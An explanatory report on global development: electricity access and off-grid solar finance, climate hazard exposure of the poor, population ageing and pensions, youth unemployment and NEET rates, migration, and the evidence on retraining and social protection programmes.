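Inter Press Service reports a UN DESA figure of roughly 730 million people without electricity, which matches the IEA's estimate for 2024 in *Access to electricity stagnates, leaving globally 730 million in the dark* (2025). The IEA now counts 720 million for 2025, 15 million fewer than a year earlier, according to *Rekordmange fikk strøm i Afrika* (Øvrebø, 2026), an article on a Norwegian energy news site.

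The World Bank's *Tracking SDG7* (2026), a press release for an annual report by five international bodies, gives a lower figure of 655 million people without electricity in 2024. The five bodies include the IEA and UN DESA, which chaired this year's edition. The IEA builds its own estimate from official statistics, utility data and sales of solar equipment, while the World Bank relies heavily on household surveys, in which people who share a neighbour's line may say they have electricity. Both estimates fell by about 11 million in 2024, so they show similarly slow progress.

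Most of the people without electricity live in sub-Saharan Africa, where new connections barely keep up with population growth. Between 2022 and 2024 the region added about 42 million connections a year while its population grew by 38 million, according to allAfrica (2026). SEforALL, an organisation that promotes energy access, reports in *Tracking SDG7* (2026) that 83 per cent of the region's urban population has electricity, compared with 33 per cent of its rural population. On current trends, 644 million people worldwide would still lack electricity in 2030.

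The lowest level of electricity access that SEforALL counts is 3 watts for four hours a day, or 12 watt-hours. That is enough for a small lamp but not for a full charge of a typical smartphone, which takes about 15 watt-hours. Some people counted as having electricity therefore can't use the phone-based AI services that might help them most.

Cooking needs far more power than lighting, and about two billion people still cook with fuels such as wood, charcoal and kerosene. According to the World Bank, household air pollution causes some 3 million deaths a year. A family with a solar lamp breathes less kerosene smoke in the evening but usually still cooks over a fire.

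### Who benefits from off-grid solar power

A solar home system has a panel, a battery and a few lamps or sockets. It can reach a remote village years before the grid does, because it needs no power line. A mini-grid supplies a whole village from shared panels and batteries, and can also run mills and fridges. According to Rinnovabili, an Italian energy news site, off-grid solar is the cheapest option for 41 per cent of the people who lack electricity, and off-grid systems provided 55 per cent of new connections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2020 and 2022.

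This boom did not last. The IEA found that the grid and mini-grids together provided nearly 90 per cent of the region's new connections in 2024, and that sales of larger home systems had fallen since 2022. Sales of very small systems grew, but the agency doesn't count lanterns and panels of up to 10 watts as access to electricity. In 2025, off-grid solar and mini-grids grew strongly again, according to Øvrebø.

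The main obstacle is that the buyer has to pay for years of electricity in advance. Suppose a solar system costs $150 and lasts five years, and a family now spends $6 a month on kerosene and phone charging. Over five years the family would spend $360, so the system saves $210, but only if the family has $150 now. If it borrows an amount P at a monthly interest rate r and repays it in n equal instalments, each instalment is

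P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

| Yearly interest | Time to repay | Monthly payment | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | $6.92 | $166 |
| 10% | 3 years | $4.84 | $174 |
| 30% | 2 years | $8.39 | $201 |
| 30% | 3 years | $6.37 | $229 |

All four loans cost less than five years of kerosene, but only the three-year loan at 10 per cent has payments below the $6 a month that the family spends now. Lenders in poor rural areas often charge far more than 10 per cent, because loans are small, collecting payments is expensive and some borrowers default. A $50 subsidy on the price would bring the payments on all four loans below $6, since even the two-year loan at 30 per cent would then cost $5.59 a month.

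Field experiments suggest that credit alone is not enough to make electricity affordable for poor households. Grimm, Lenz and colleagues (2020) measured how much rural households in Rwanda would pay for solar equipment. The households were willing to spend a substantial part of their budgets, but less than the equipment cost, and giving them more time to pay made little difference. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020) found a similar problem with grid connections in Kenya. Nearly every household in their experiment accepted a free connection, about a quarter accepted one at $171, and almost nobody paid the full price of $398. Even the free connections had little measurable effect on people's incomes or health in the following years, probably because few households could afford appliances. For poor people to benefit from electricity, governments may also have to help them get equipment such as pumps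 and sewing machines.

Who benefits from an electricity subsidy depends on its design. If the state takes 10 cents off every kilowatt-hour, a family that uses 20 a month gets $2, a rich household with air conditioning that uses 300 gets $30, and a family without a connection gets nothing. Limiting the discount to the first 30 kilowatt-hours cuts the rich household's share to $3, but four poor families who share a meter also get only $3 between them. Subsidising new connections is better targeted because it excludes everyone who already has power. The World Bank recommends targeted subsidies because many households near a power line can't afford the connection fee or the wiring.

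Prices also affect how much electricity people use once they are connected. In many African countries, electricity tariffs have risen faster than household incomes over the past decade. According to the IEA, average consumption among households with electricity in sub-Saharan Africa has fallen by about a quarter, partly for this reason and partly because newly connected households use little.

### What the 887 million figure means

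UN DESA reports that about 887 million of the 1.1 billion people in multidimensional poverty are exposed to at least one major climate hazard. Both numbers come from the October 2025 edition of the multidimensional poverty index, *Overlapping Hardships*, which combined household surveys with maps of four hazards.

| Hazard | Poor people exposed |
|---|---|
| High heat | 608 million |
| Air pollution | 577 million |
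| Floods | 465 million |
| Drought | 207 million |

These figures add up to more than 887 million because about 651 million people face at least two hazards, and 309 million face at least three.

The researchers counted poor people as exposed if the hazard in their area passed a set threshold, whether or not it had harmed them. A family in a flood-prone district counts even if its own house stands on a hill. The actual damage depends on the quality of the house, the family's savings and whether anybody warned them in time. For example, the United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) reports that disasters affected an average of 123 million people a year over the past decade, more than twice as many as before, but that disaster mortality fell by 65 per cent as countries prepared better.

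The figure also reflects more than the effects of climate change. Parts of the Sahel and northern India were dangerously hot long before people burned much coal. The figure also counts air pollution, which is not usually considered a climate hazard, though much of it comes from the same fuels that warm the planet. And it doesn't show that poor people are more exposed than their neighbours. In South Asia, 99 per cent of poor people face at least one of the hazards, so nearly all of the region's richer people must face one too. Poor people suffer more mainly because they work outdoors, live in weaker houses and have fewer resources to help them recover.

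### Whether the losses are a reason for delay

In his foreword, Guterres lists climate change among the threats to lives and livelihoods and asks for all countries to be able to take part in the green transition. His foreword therefore doesn't support reading UN DESA's warnings about miners as an argument for a slower transition. A slower transition would also expose the 887 million to worse hazards for longer.

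Some benefits of a faster transition, however, arrive much sooner than others. Closing a coal plant cleans the air nearby within days, which matters to many of the 577 million people exposed to air pollution. Lower emissions reduce heat and flooding only over decades, and closing a single plant makes almost no difference to either. But a miner's loss is immediate and easy to see. Banerjee (2026) warns in *Energy Transition only Works if Development Works* that a badly managed transition can cause inflation and a political backlash that stalls reform. Compensating miners therefore makes sense even for a government that cares only about emissions, and it costs far less than keeping mines open to protect their wages.

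The energy transition is not moving especially fast. Four of the five scenarios in the IEA's November 2026 outlook show only small reductions in fossil-fuel demand (Beer 2026, *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*). Coal demand peaks before 2030 and then declines gradually, according to *IEA*, a trade-press article from Industrial Info Resources. At that pace, most governments have time to prepare coal regions before the mines close.

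The argument for delaying the energy transition is strongest in countries that have hardly any electricity. Low-income countries have 34 watts of renewable capacity per person, compared with 1,224 in high-income countries, according to the World Bank. If Malawi built a gas plant to run its hospitals, the effect on the climate would be negligible. The 20 countries that use about three quarters of the world's energy can't make the same argument, and how much hotter Malawi becomes depends mostly on their emissions.

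## How ageing and young populations change who is left out

Malawi, like most countries that lack electricity, has a very young population, while most rich countries are ageing quickly. According to *Population Age Structures of Countries* (Chamie, 2026), half the population is 21 or younger in about 50 countries and territories, and 42 or older in about as many. Most of the young populations are in Africa, and most of the old ones are in Europe and East Asia. Young countries have to find work for people who have never had a job, while in old countries pensioners and the relatives who look after them are at greater risk of being left out.

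### Spain and Nigeria in 2026 and 2050

The old-age dependency ratio is the number of people aged 65 and over per 100 people of working age, usually 15 to 64. This table uses UN projections republished in GeoRank's *Demographics of Nigeria compared to Spain*.

| | Spain 2026 | Spain 2050 | Nigeria 2026 | Nigeria 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 12.5% | 11.5% | 40.3% | 31.1% |
| 15 to 64 | 65.6% | 52.6% | 56.6% | 64.4% |
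| 65 and over | 21.9% | 36.0% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Old-age dependency ratio | 33.4 | 68.4 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| Children and older people per 100 of working age | 52 | 90 | 77 | 55 |

In 2026, Spain has 33.4 older people for every 100 people of working age (21.9 divided by 65.6), or three people of working age for each older person. By 2050 it will have one and a half. In Nigeria, the number of working-age people per older person will fall from 18 to 14. If children are also counted as dependants, Nigeria now has more dependants per person of working age than Spain, but it will have far fewer in 2050.

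Some countries are ageing even faster than Spain. South Korea's old-age dependency ratio rises from 31.2 to 75.6 over the same period and China's from 21.6 to 52.3, while the United States' rises only from 29.3 to 37.9, according to *Old Age Dependency* (Fleck, 2026). The OECD's ratios are higher because it counts working age from 20. Its figure for South Korea in 2050 is 80.

Our World in Data's *Old-age dependency ratio* (2026) points out that the ratio does not measure who actually works. For example, a 16-year-old Spanish schoolgirl counts as working age, while a 67-year-old shopkeeper counts as a dependant.

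The UN's projections date from 2024, and it has postponed the next revision to 2027, according to Visic in *Nigeria Population Pyramid (2026)*. The projections are more reliable for the number of older people than for the number of workers. The OECD warns that past projections have consistently overestimated birth rates. The figures for Nigeria also build on a 2006 census. Migration matters most for Spain. In 2024 Spain's statistics office expected the share of people aged 65 and over to peak at about 30.5 per cent around 2055, well below the UN's 36 per cent, largely because it assumed more immigration. Pension researchers therefore often use several sets of projections. *Aging, Population Projections, and Public Pensions* (İmrohoroğlu, 2025), for example, uses American and Japanese forecasts as well as the UN's.

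### Pensions and unpaid care

In most public pension systems, today's workers pay for today's pensions. If everyone aged 65 and over receives a pension, the share of wages that workers have to contribute is

contribution rate = (dependency ratio / 100) × (average pension / average wage) / (share of working-age people in work).

If the average pension is half the average wage and 70 per cent of working-age people have a job, Spain's ratios of older to working-age people imply a contribution rate of 24 per cent in 2026 and 49 per cent in 2050. Raising employment to 80 per cent would reduce the 2050 rate only to 43 per cent. To keep the rate at 24 per cent, the government could halve pensions relative to wages or raise the pension age to roughly 74. In practice, governments combine such measures and add money from general taxation.

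Raising the pension age and paying low pensions hurt different people. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Italy's pension age is on course to reach 70. That will be hard for a roofer with a bad back, though a lawyer may not mind. Low pensions do the most harm to people without savings. South Korea only started its national pension in 1988, so many people retired with few years of contributions, and more than 40 per cent of older people were poor in both 2015 and 2020, according to the U.S. Census Bureau (2026).

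Women do most of the unpaid care and then tend to receive smaller pensions. The U.S. Census Bureau reports that in many OECD countries, three in five carers aged 50 and over are women. The ILO estimated that in 2023 care responsibilities, including childcare, kept 708 million women out of the labour force worldwide, compared with 40 million men. A woman of 55 who gives up her job to look after her mother loses her wage immediately and part of her pension later. If her pension scheme credits 1.5 per cent of her wage for each year of contributions, five years of care will reduce her pension by 7.5 per cent of that wage for the rest of her life.

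The need for elder care is growing fastest outside the countries with the best pensions. UN Women (2025) projects that the number of people aged 65 and over in Asia and the Pacific will double from 436 million in 2023 to 896 million in 2050. Even countries with very young populations will need more of it. In *Uganda’s demographic turning point*, Nalubwama writes that the number of people aged 60 and over in Uganda, Rwanda, Malawi and Zimbabwe will roughly quadruple by 2050, and that Uganda has very little formal care for them. Without formal care, the work will fall mostly to daughters and daughters-in-law.

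### When services move online

Older people can also lose access to services they have used all their lives. In 2022 Carlos San Juan, a 78-year-old retired doctor in Valencia, collected more than 600,000 signatures protesting that Spanish banks were closing branches and sending customers to apps and cash machines. His slogan was "I'm old, not an idiot". The banks agreed to extend their counter hours and give older customers priority.

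In 2023 only 28 per cent of people aged 65 to 74 in the European Union had at least basic digital skills, compared with 56 per cent of everyone aged 16 to 74, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Those figures leave out people over 74, who are probably even less likely to have these skills. A pensioner who can't use a website may have to give a neighbour her password, which exposes her to fraud.

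Some of this gap will close by itself, because people who are 55 now have used the internet at work for decades. But eyesight, memory and hand control decline with age, and banks and ministries keep changing their systems. A man who managed online banking at 65 may be unable to use it at 82 when the bank introduces face recognition. Keeping a counter and a staffed phone line open costs little compared with pensions, and it also helps migrants and people with disabilities.

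### Whether machines replace the missing workers

Ageing gives employers a reason to automate. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared how quickly countries aged with how many industrial robots they installed between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s. They measured ageing by the ratio of workers over 55 to those aged 21 to 55, who do most of the physical work in factories. Countries that aged faster installed more robots, and ageing alone accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in robot installation between countries.

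Ageing encourages firms to buy robots because a shortage of middle-aged workers pushes up wages. A robot that costs $100,000 and replaces one worker for five years pays off only if that worker costs more than $20,000 a year. Acemoglu and Restrepo found the strongest effect in industries that relied on middle-aged workers and had tasks that robots could do. They also used birth rates from decades earlier to predict ageing, which makes a causal reading fairly convincing, since robots bought in 2005 can't have caused a fall in births in 1965.

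Earlier research found no sign that output per person had grown more slowly in ageing countries since 1990. But the OECD expects ageing to reduce output per person by 14 per cent by 2060 (*Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems*, 2025). The past may be a poor guide because few countries have yet aged as sharply as Spain and South Korea are expected to.

AI may not fill the same labour shortages as robots. The ILO estimates that only a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with any exposure to AI. That is hard to reconcile with Development Asia's *Asia's Graying Workforce*, an article on an Asian Development Bank website, which states that AI could displace up to 90 per cent of jobs in East Asia and the Pacific. Generative AI mostly does office tasks and appears to reduce the hiring of beginners, while ageing countries are short of carers, nurses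 and builders. An ageing country could therefore have unemployed graduates and understaffed nursing homes at the same time.

Robots don't necessarily replace care workers. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka found that Japanese nursing homes with robots, such as devices for lifting patients, employed more staff than other homes, with most of the extra staff on part-time or temporary contracts. The robots made it easier to keep staff, but nurses on regular contracts earned less.

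### Too few good jobs in young countries

Based on Visic's age-group figures, about 6.1 million Nigerians will turn 15 each year over the next five years, and 0.9 million will turn 65. In Spain, about 490,000 people will turn 15 each year and 680,000 will turn 65. UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa, projects that the continent's population aged 20 to 64 will grow from 883 million in 2024 to 1.6 billion in 2050. That is an average increase of about 28 million people a year.

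When birth rates fall, a country has fewer children to support and still few old people, so families and governments can save and invest more. Economists call this the demographic dividend. UN DESA's *On the path to an older population* notes that the opportunity often lasts for several decades but ends once the older population grows faster. South Korea used the dividend to build an export industry. A country that has no jobs for its young workers gets a larger workforce without the dividend.

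Few young people in poor countries can afford to wait for a good job. Most start selling something or help on a family farm. If 20 traders join 100 already at a market, and customers spend no more than before, average takings fall by a sixth. The newcomers count as employed, but the existing traders earn less. In low-income countries, only one in five young adults has a secure paid job, according to Xinhua's *Young people face growing barriers to financial independence, family life* (2026), which covers a report by the UN Population Fund.

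Official unemployment rates miss most of this. According to Donor Platform's *Global Employment Trends for Youth 2026*, some of the sharpest recent rises in youth unemployment were in richer economies, partly because people there can live on benefits or with their parents while they look for work.

Frustration about jobs can become political. Global Issues' *After post-pandemic improvement, youth unemployment is rising again* (2026) reports that youth unemployment was one of the grievances behind the 2025 protests in Nepal, after which the prime minister resigned. Corruption and a social media ban also drove the protests, and many countries with worse job markets have had no such revolt.

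### Why young women are more often NEET

In 2025, 27 per cent of young women were not in employment, education or training (NEET), according to UN DESA. The rate for young men was less than half that, at 13.1 per cent, according to ILO figures cited in Altiorem's *Global employment trends for youth 2026*. In total, 257 million young people were NEET, but only 67 million were unemployed. At least 190 million, about three quarters, were therefore not looking for work or not available for it, so more vacancies alone would not help many of them.

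The gap between the sexes is widest in South Asia, North Africa and the Arab States, where many women marry early, do the housework and lack safe transport, and some families object to their working. These norms can change. Robert Jensen sent recruiters for call centres and similar firms to randomly chosen villages in northern India for three years. Over that period, women aged 15 to 21 there became more likely to work and 5 to 6 percentage points less likely to marry. In Saudi Arabia, Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men supported women's right to work outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers told them the true share, the proportion who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23 to 32 per cent.

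In sub-Saharan Africa the gap is smaller, because most poor women have to farm or trade. Pregnancy, school fees and war force many girls out of school, and the work they find is usually insecure. In Latin America, early motherhood and care for younger siblings explain much of the gap.

The gaps between young women and young men are much smaller in Europe and North America. In Britain, young men have recently been more likely than young women to be not in employment, education or training (NEET), and poor mental health keeps many of both sexes out of work. Young people with disabilities are left out everywhere. Xinhua reports that 49 per cent of them are neither in school nor employed, a higher share than for young women as a whole.

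### What migration can relieve

Migration could in principle help both ageing countries that lack workers and young countries that lack jobs, but it can help the ageing countries much more. On the figures above, Spain would need about 200,000 more people of working age each year to keep its workforce from shrinking, while Nigeria's working-age population grows by up to 5 million a year. Even if Nigerians filled the entire Spanish gap, they would account for only about 4 per cent of that growth.

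Immigration can't stop a population from ageing. To hold its dependency ratio at 33.4 in 2050, Spain would need about twice as many people of working age as the UN projects, and these people would later grow old themselves. According to a UN study from 2000, South Korea would have needed more than five billion immigrants by 2050 to keep its ratio constant.

Migrants can gain a great deal from moving. New Zealand admits some Tongans by lottery, which allowed McKenzie, Gibson and Stillman to compare winning applicants with losing ones. Winners who moved earned 263 per cent more within a year. Many migrants also send money home, which pays for food and school fees. But the country of origin may lose nurses it has paid to train, and a woman who leaves the Philippines to care for an older person in Italy can't look after her own father.

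The United Nations says migrants' contribution to inclusive growth is widely recognised, yet Guterres lists them in his foreword among those with unequal access to services and representation. Governments often restrict migrants' rights even though employers want their work. A work permit tied to one employer makes it risky to complain about unpaid wages. Many engineers drive taxis because their new country doesn't recognise their degrees, and people who move between countries can lose pension contributions. The ILO estimated in 2020 that migrants in high-income countries earned about 13 per cent less an hour than citizens.

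Hainmueller, Hangartner and Lawrence studied refugees in Switzerland who had waited different lengths of time for an asylum decision. Each additional year of waiting reduced their later employment rate by 4 to 5 percentage points, probably because waiting discouraged them.

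## What retraining and social protection achieve

Long periods without work can reduce people's chances of finding a job later, as the Swiss refugees' experience suggests. Governments use retraining to shorten these periods and social protection to keep families out of poverty in the meantime. UN DESA wants training for workers affected by AI to be continuous, according to UN News, but most of the evidence on training comes from courses for unemployed people. That evidence is a better guide to retraining after a job loss than to regular training for people still in work.

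### How to tell whether a course works

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) reports that about 70 per cent of recent participants in the main American employment programme had a job within a year of leaving it. This doesn't show that the programme helped, because many would have found work anyway. People usually sign up soon after losing a job, when their earnings are unusually low, so their earnings tend to recover even if they learn nothing.

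A lottery among applicants solves this problem. Suppose 2,000 unemployed people apply for a three-month course, and researchers offer places to 1,000 of them at random. Of these, 800 finish the course. A year later, 523 of the 1,000 people with an offer have a job, compared with 500 of the 1,000 without one. The offer has raised employment by 2.3 percentage points. If it made no difference to the 200 who didn't finish, the course raised employment among the 800 who did by 23 people, or 2.9 points. At $1,000 per graduate, the government has spent $800,000 to get 23 more people into work, or about $35,000 each.

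Results from a lottery can still mislead if researchers lose track of people. In McKenzie (2017), *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?*, all but one of the trials reviewed had lost at least 18 per cent of participants by the final survey, and one had lost 46 per cent. In the invented trial, losing 200 people from each group could hide or create a difference of 23 jobs. Trained people may also exaggerate their success out of gratitude. Social security records avoid both problems, but they miss informal jobs.

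Some trials separate the effect of training from that of other help. *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) describes an American experiment that randomly assigned people to three groups. The first could use only basic services, the second also got help with job search and placement, and the third could get training as well. The difference in outcomes between the second and third groups measures the effect of offering training, but it understates the effect of the training itself if people who weren't offered it find courses elsewhere.

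### Average effects in rich and developing countries

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combined 857 estimates from 207 studies, mostly in rich countries. About half of the estimates concern training, and the rest concern help with job search, subsidised jobs or a mixture. The table shows the effects of all these programmes on employment, in percentage points, and the share of estimates that were positive and statistically significant.

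| Time since the programme ended | Mean effect | Median effect | Clearly positive estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one year | 1.6 | 1.0 | 40% |
| About two years | 5.4 | 3.0 | 52% |
| About three years | 8.7 | 4.9 | 61% |

Training has little effect at first because people on a course usually stop looking for work, which economists call the lock-in effect. Its benefits appear mainly in the second year. The further rise in the table may be misleading, since different studies cover different periods. The average change in effect was about zero among programmes that Card and his co-authors could follow from the second year to the third.

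American men with a two-year college degree are about ten percentage points more likely to have a job than those who only finished high school, so a lasting gain of five points would be worth having. But a few programmes did exceptionally well, which pulled the mean effects well above the medians, and hardly any of the studies compare benefits with costs. The effects were larger for women and the long-term unemployed, and smaller for young people and older workers, two of the groups that UN DESA most wants to help.

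Results in developing countries are weaker. McKenzie reviewed 12 evaluations of vocational training in eight countries, nearly all of them randomised. Offering a course raised employment by an average of 2.3 percentage points and earnings by $19 a month, usually measured 12 to 18 months later. Most courses cost between $500 and $1,700 per person, or $17,000 to $60,000 for each additional person in work. The extra earnings typically take at least three or four years to cover the cost, and the gains faded in some of the trials that followed people for longer.

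Cheap courses can pay off much sooner. An Indian charity taught women tailoring for about $13 each, and their income rose by $2.40 a month, so the course paid for itself within six months. That gain nearly doubled their average earnings, but only because most of them had earned almost nothing before.

McKenzie points out that a year of schooling raises earnings by about 10 per cent on average, so a three-month course can't be expected to transform a career. A shortage of jobs is often a bigger problem than a shortage of skills. In Jordan, for example, employers took more than two weeks to fill only 6 per cent of vacancies, according to Carranza and McKenzie's *Job Training and Job Search Assistance Policies in Developing Countries* (2023). They see a limited role for government training, but consider firm growth a necessary part of any jobs policy. UN DESA's advice not to rely solely on new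 jobs is sensible as long as governments don't neglect job creation.

If jobs are scarce, a trained person may take one that somebody else would have got. In trials that compare individuals, this counts as a success. To measure this displacement, Crépon and colleagues (2013) varied the share of young French jobseekers who received intensive help with job search across 235 local areas. The help temporarily increased recipients' chances of finding a stable job, but this came partly at the expense of other jobseekers, most strongly where jobs were scarce.

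### The most successful programmes

In the United States, the retraining programmes with the best results prepare people for particular jobs in industries that are hiring. Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes for low-wage workers and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 per cent. The gains came mainly from participants entering better-paid occupations, and to a lesser extent from more of them finding work.

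Year Up, one of these programmes, gives young adults six months of full-time training in fields such as IT support and finance, followed by a six-month internship. In a trial with about 2,500 people, it raised earnings by around $7,000 a year for at least five years. It cost about $28,000 per participant, so the extra earnings exceeded the cost after roughly four years. Employers paid more than half of this cost because they wanted the interns, which is good evidence that they found the skills useful.

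In Uganda, Alfonsi and colleagues (2020) compared six months of vocational training, which cost about $470 per person, with six months of training inside a firm. Both helped young people find work. The gains from firm training came quickly but faded, while those from vocational training grew and lasted. Vocational trainees had a certificate to show other employers after losing a job, while firm trainees had little proof of what they had learned.

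These programmes lasted longer than most and gave employers a reason to trust the trainees. A review by Levy Yeyati and colleagues also finds that length, financial incentives, individual follow-up and good targeting matter for success. But the American programmes also screened applicants for ability and motivation, so the same course would probably do less for a randomly chosen unemployed person. The programmes are also hard to expand, because a city that needs 300 IT technicians a year can't absorb 3,000.

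Public programmes rarely spend as much per trainee as Year Up. Around 200,000 Americans a year receive government training vouchers at a total cost of $500 million, or $2,500 each, less than a tenth of Year Up's cost. Jacobs and Canedy found the best outcomes among apprentices, who made up only 2 per cent of trainees in 2023–24. But their data have no control group, and employers choose their apprentices, so some of that success would probably have come without the training.

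### Retraining people whose jobs are exposed to AI

The most relevant study of AI, *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), covers about 108,000 periods of publicly funded training in the United States between 2012 and 2023. It matches each trainee with a similar person who received only job-search help. Both had left the same broad type of occupation, with a similar exposure to AI, and finished their programmes in the same year.

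Trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 (roughly 14 per cent) more a quarter than matched workers. Those who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained only about $1,040. In a later version of the paper, with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for exposed workers grew from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mostly because people moved to less exposed jobs. A call-centre worker may therefore gain more from training as an electrician than from learning to supervise chatbots.

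These gains are far above the usual estimates, which is a reason for caution. Caseworkers decided who could train, and they may have picked the most promising people in ways the data don't record. The researchers also followed people for only three quarters after training, and their main sample includes only those who found work again. Randomised trials of American retraining have been much more disappointing.

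Hyman and colleagues found that retraining had the largest effects when employers were short of workers, while Card and colleagues found that programmes tend to work better in recessions. If Hyman and colleagues are right, retraining would help least when AI has reduced hiring in many occupations at once.

Jacobs and Canedy are more pessimistic. They examined 23 million completed periods in the American programme since 2017, and only about 5 per cent included any training. Where the records were good enough to tell, 45 per cent of participants returned to the same industry and 27 per cent to the same occupation. Few moved to less routine work. The two studies are compatible, because a person can earn more after training without being any safer from automation. Jacobs and Canedy's index measures how routine a job is rather than its exposure to AI, so a cashier who becomes a paralegal counts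 as safer even though AI can do paralegal work.

Some governments are still paying for AI-related training. Four of the first 14 recipients of an American training fund launched in 2025 included AI-related sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor*. The fund also prioritizes building AI infrastructure, which needs electricians as well as programmers. The lower gains that Hyman and colleagues found for AI-exposed occupations therefore give reason for caution about only part of this spending.

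Evidence on continuous training for people in work is thinner. Schwerdt and colleagues (2012) evaluated a Swiss lottery that gave about 2,400 adults vouchers for courses of their choice. The vouchers had no significant effect on average earnings or employment a year later. People with little education appeared to benefit most but were least likely to use them. A general right to training could therefore mainly subsidise people who would have taken courses anyway.

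Many workers exposed to AI may not need public retraining. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimates that 23.9 million of the 34.7 million most exposed American workers are better placed than the typical worker to cope with losing a job. Spending $28,000 on each of the others who loses a job would be expensive, but it would probably be more useful than giving everyone a $2,500 voucher.

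### How a benefit protects a family after a job loss

Few poor people can go six months without an income to attend a course. Those who don't retrain also need money while they look for work, and without it they may have to give up things that would help them earn more later.

Suppose a father earns $100 a month and a mother earns $40 with a sewing machine. The father loses his job for four months. The family cuts its spending to $100 a month, which leaves it $60 short each month, or $240 in total. It has $60 in savings. To find the other $180, the parents could sell the sewing machine and send their 14-year-old son to work. But when the father finds a job, the family will earn $40 a month less than before, and the son may never return to school. A benefit of $50 a month would reduce the total shortfall to $40, which the savings would cover. The benefit would cost the state $200, as much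 as the family loses in five months without the machine.

Duryea, Lam and Levison (2007) studied more than 100,000 children in Brazilian cities and found that they were more likely to leave school and start work when their father became unemployed. For 16-year-old girls, the chance of starting work rose by as much as half. In Mexico, de Janvry and colleagues (2006) found that cash payments conditional on school attendance largely kept children enrolled when their parents lost work or fell ill. The payments didn't stop parents from also sending children to work, so some pupils probably had less time and energy to learn.

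### Who is covered

According to the ILO's *World Social Protection Report 2024–26*, 52.4 per cent of the world's population has at least one social protection benefit, up from less than 43 per cent in 2015. The other 3.8 billion people have none. The International Trade Union Confederation blames this gap largely on insufficient funding.

Counting people as covered if they receive "at least one benefit" is a low standard. A mother who receives a small child allowance counts even if she would get nothing after losing her job. Unemployment benefits, the protection that matters most after a job loss, are among the rarest. According to the ILO, only 16.7 per cent of unemployed people receive them, while nearly 80 per cent of people above retirement age receive a pension. In low-income countries, fewer than one person in ten has any benefit.

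Informal work is the main reason. UN DESA's figure of 58 per cent matches the ILO's estimate that 2.1 billion of the world's 3.6 billion workers are informal. In sub-Saharan Africa the share is around 90 per cent, according to NJFAC's *More than 2.1 billion of world’s 3.6 billion workers* (2026), a post by an American jobs campaign. Altiorem's *World of work series* reports that informality is rising in low-income countries.

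Most unemployment insurance depends on a payroll. An employer deducts a share of each wage, adds its own contribution and reports both to the insurance fund. When the worker loses the job, the fund can check how much she earned and for how long. A woman who sells vegetables has no employer. She would have to pay both shares herself out of an income that changes daily, and the fund couldn't easily tell whether she had lost her work or just had a bad week. Informality and lack of cover are also linked partly by definition, because statisticians usually count employees as informal if their employers don't pay social contributions for them.

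### Ways to reach informal workers

The ILO wants governments to extend social protection to groups such as self-employed people, domestic workers and farm workers, according to BusinessDay. One way is to make it easier and cheaper to contribute. Since 2009, very small businesses in Brazil have been able to register online and make a single monthly payment, now about 5 per cent of the minimum wage plus a small tax. In return, the owner gets a pension, sick pay and maternity pay. Millions have joined, although many later fall behind with their payments.

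Lower contributions seem to encourage informal businesses to register more than simpler paperwork does. Rocha, Ulyssea and Rachter (2018) found that simpler registration alone had no effect in Brazil, while a later cut in contributions led existing informal businesses to register. But contributions this low don't cover the cost of the benefits, so other taxpayers pay the rest.

A state can use taxes to pay a pension to everyone over 65, or an allowance for every child, if it can establish people's ages and deliver the money. Togo made similar payments to informal workers in 2020, when the pandemic closed their businesses. They applied by mobile phone with their voter cards and received around $20 a month in mobile money, often within minutes. People without a phone or a voter card missed out.

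Free benefits can also discourage people from working formally. Bosch and Campos-Vazquez (2014) found that Mexico's introduction of nearly free health insurance for people without formal jobs reduced the number of small and medium-sized firms, and of workers in them, that registered for social security. The ILO argues that extending coverage helps workers move into formal employment, but the Mexican case suggests that this depends on whether formal workers get something extra for their contributions.

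### A cash experiment in Kenya

Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied how giving cash to the poorest households affected entire communities. The charity GiveDirectly gave more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya about $1,000 each, roughly three quarters of a household's yearly spending. From a group of 653 villages, the researchers randomly selected those where poor households would receive the money, choosing a third of the villages in some areas and two thirds in others. This let them measure the effect on people who received no money but lived near people who did.

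About a year and a half after the payments, recipients were consuming around 12 per cent more, and households that received nothing about 13 per cent more, than they would have without the programme. Recipients spent much of their money in local shops and businesses, which then paid more in wages. A later study of the same area found that deaths among recipients' infants had fallen by nearly half.

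The money came from foreign donors, so the results are a limited guide to benefits funded by taxes. Taxes reduce what taxpayers can spend, so the gain to people who don't receive the benefits would probably be smaller. A single large grant also differs from a monthly benefit because it lets a family buy a cow or a metal roof at once.

### Work incentives, targeting errors and inflation

Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2017) re-examined seven randomised trials of government cash programmes in six developing countries and found no systematic reduction in work, contrary to the common objection that cash benefits lead people to work less. Most of the families were too poor to live on the payments alone.

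The objection is stronger in rich countries, where payments are larger. In an American experiment, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group who got $50. Unemployment benefits can discourage work more, because people lose them when they take a job. If the father in the example gets $50 a month while unemployed, a job paying $100 makes him only $50 better off. But in Germany, each extra month of entitlement lengthened the time out of work by only a few days. Gerard and Gonzaga (2021) found that longer benefits in Brazil also delayed the return to formal jobs, but at little cost, since many recipients would not have found a formal job quickly anyway.

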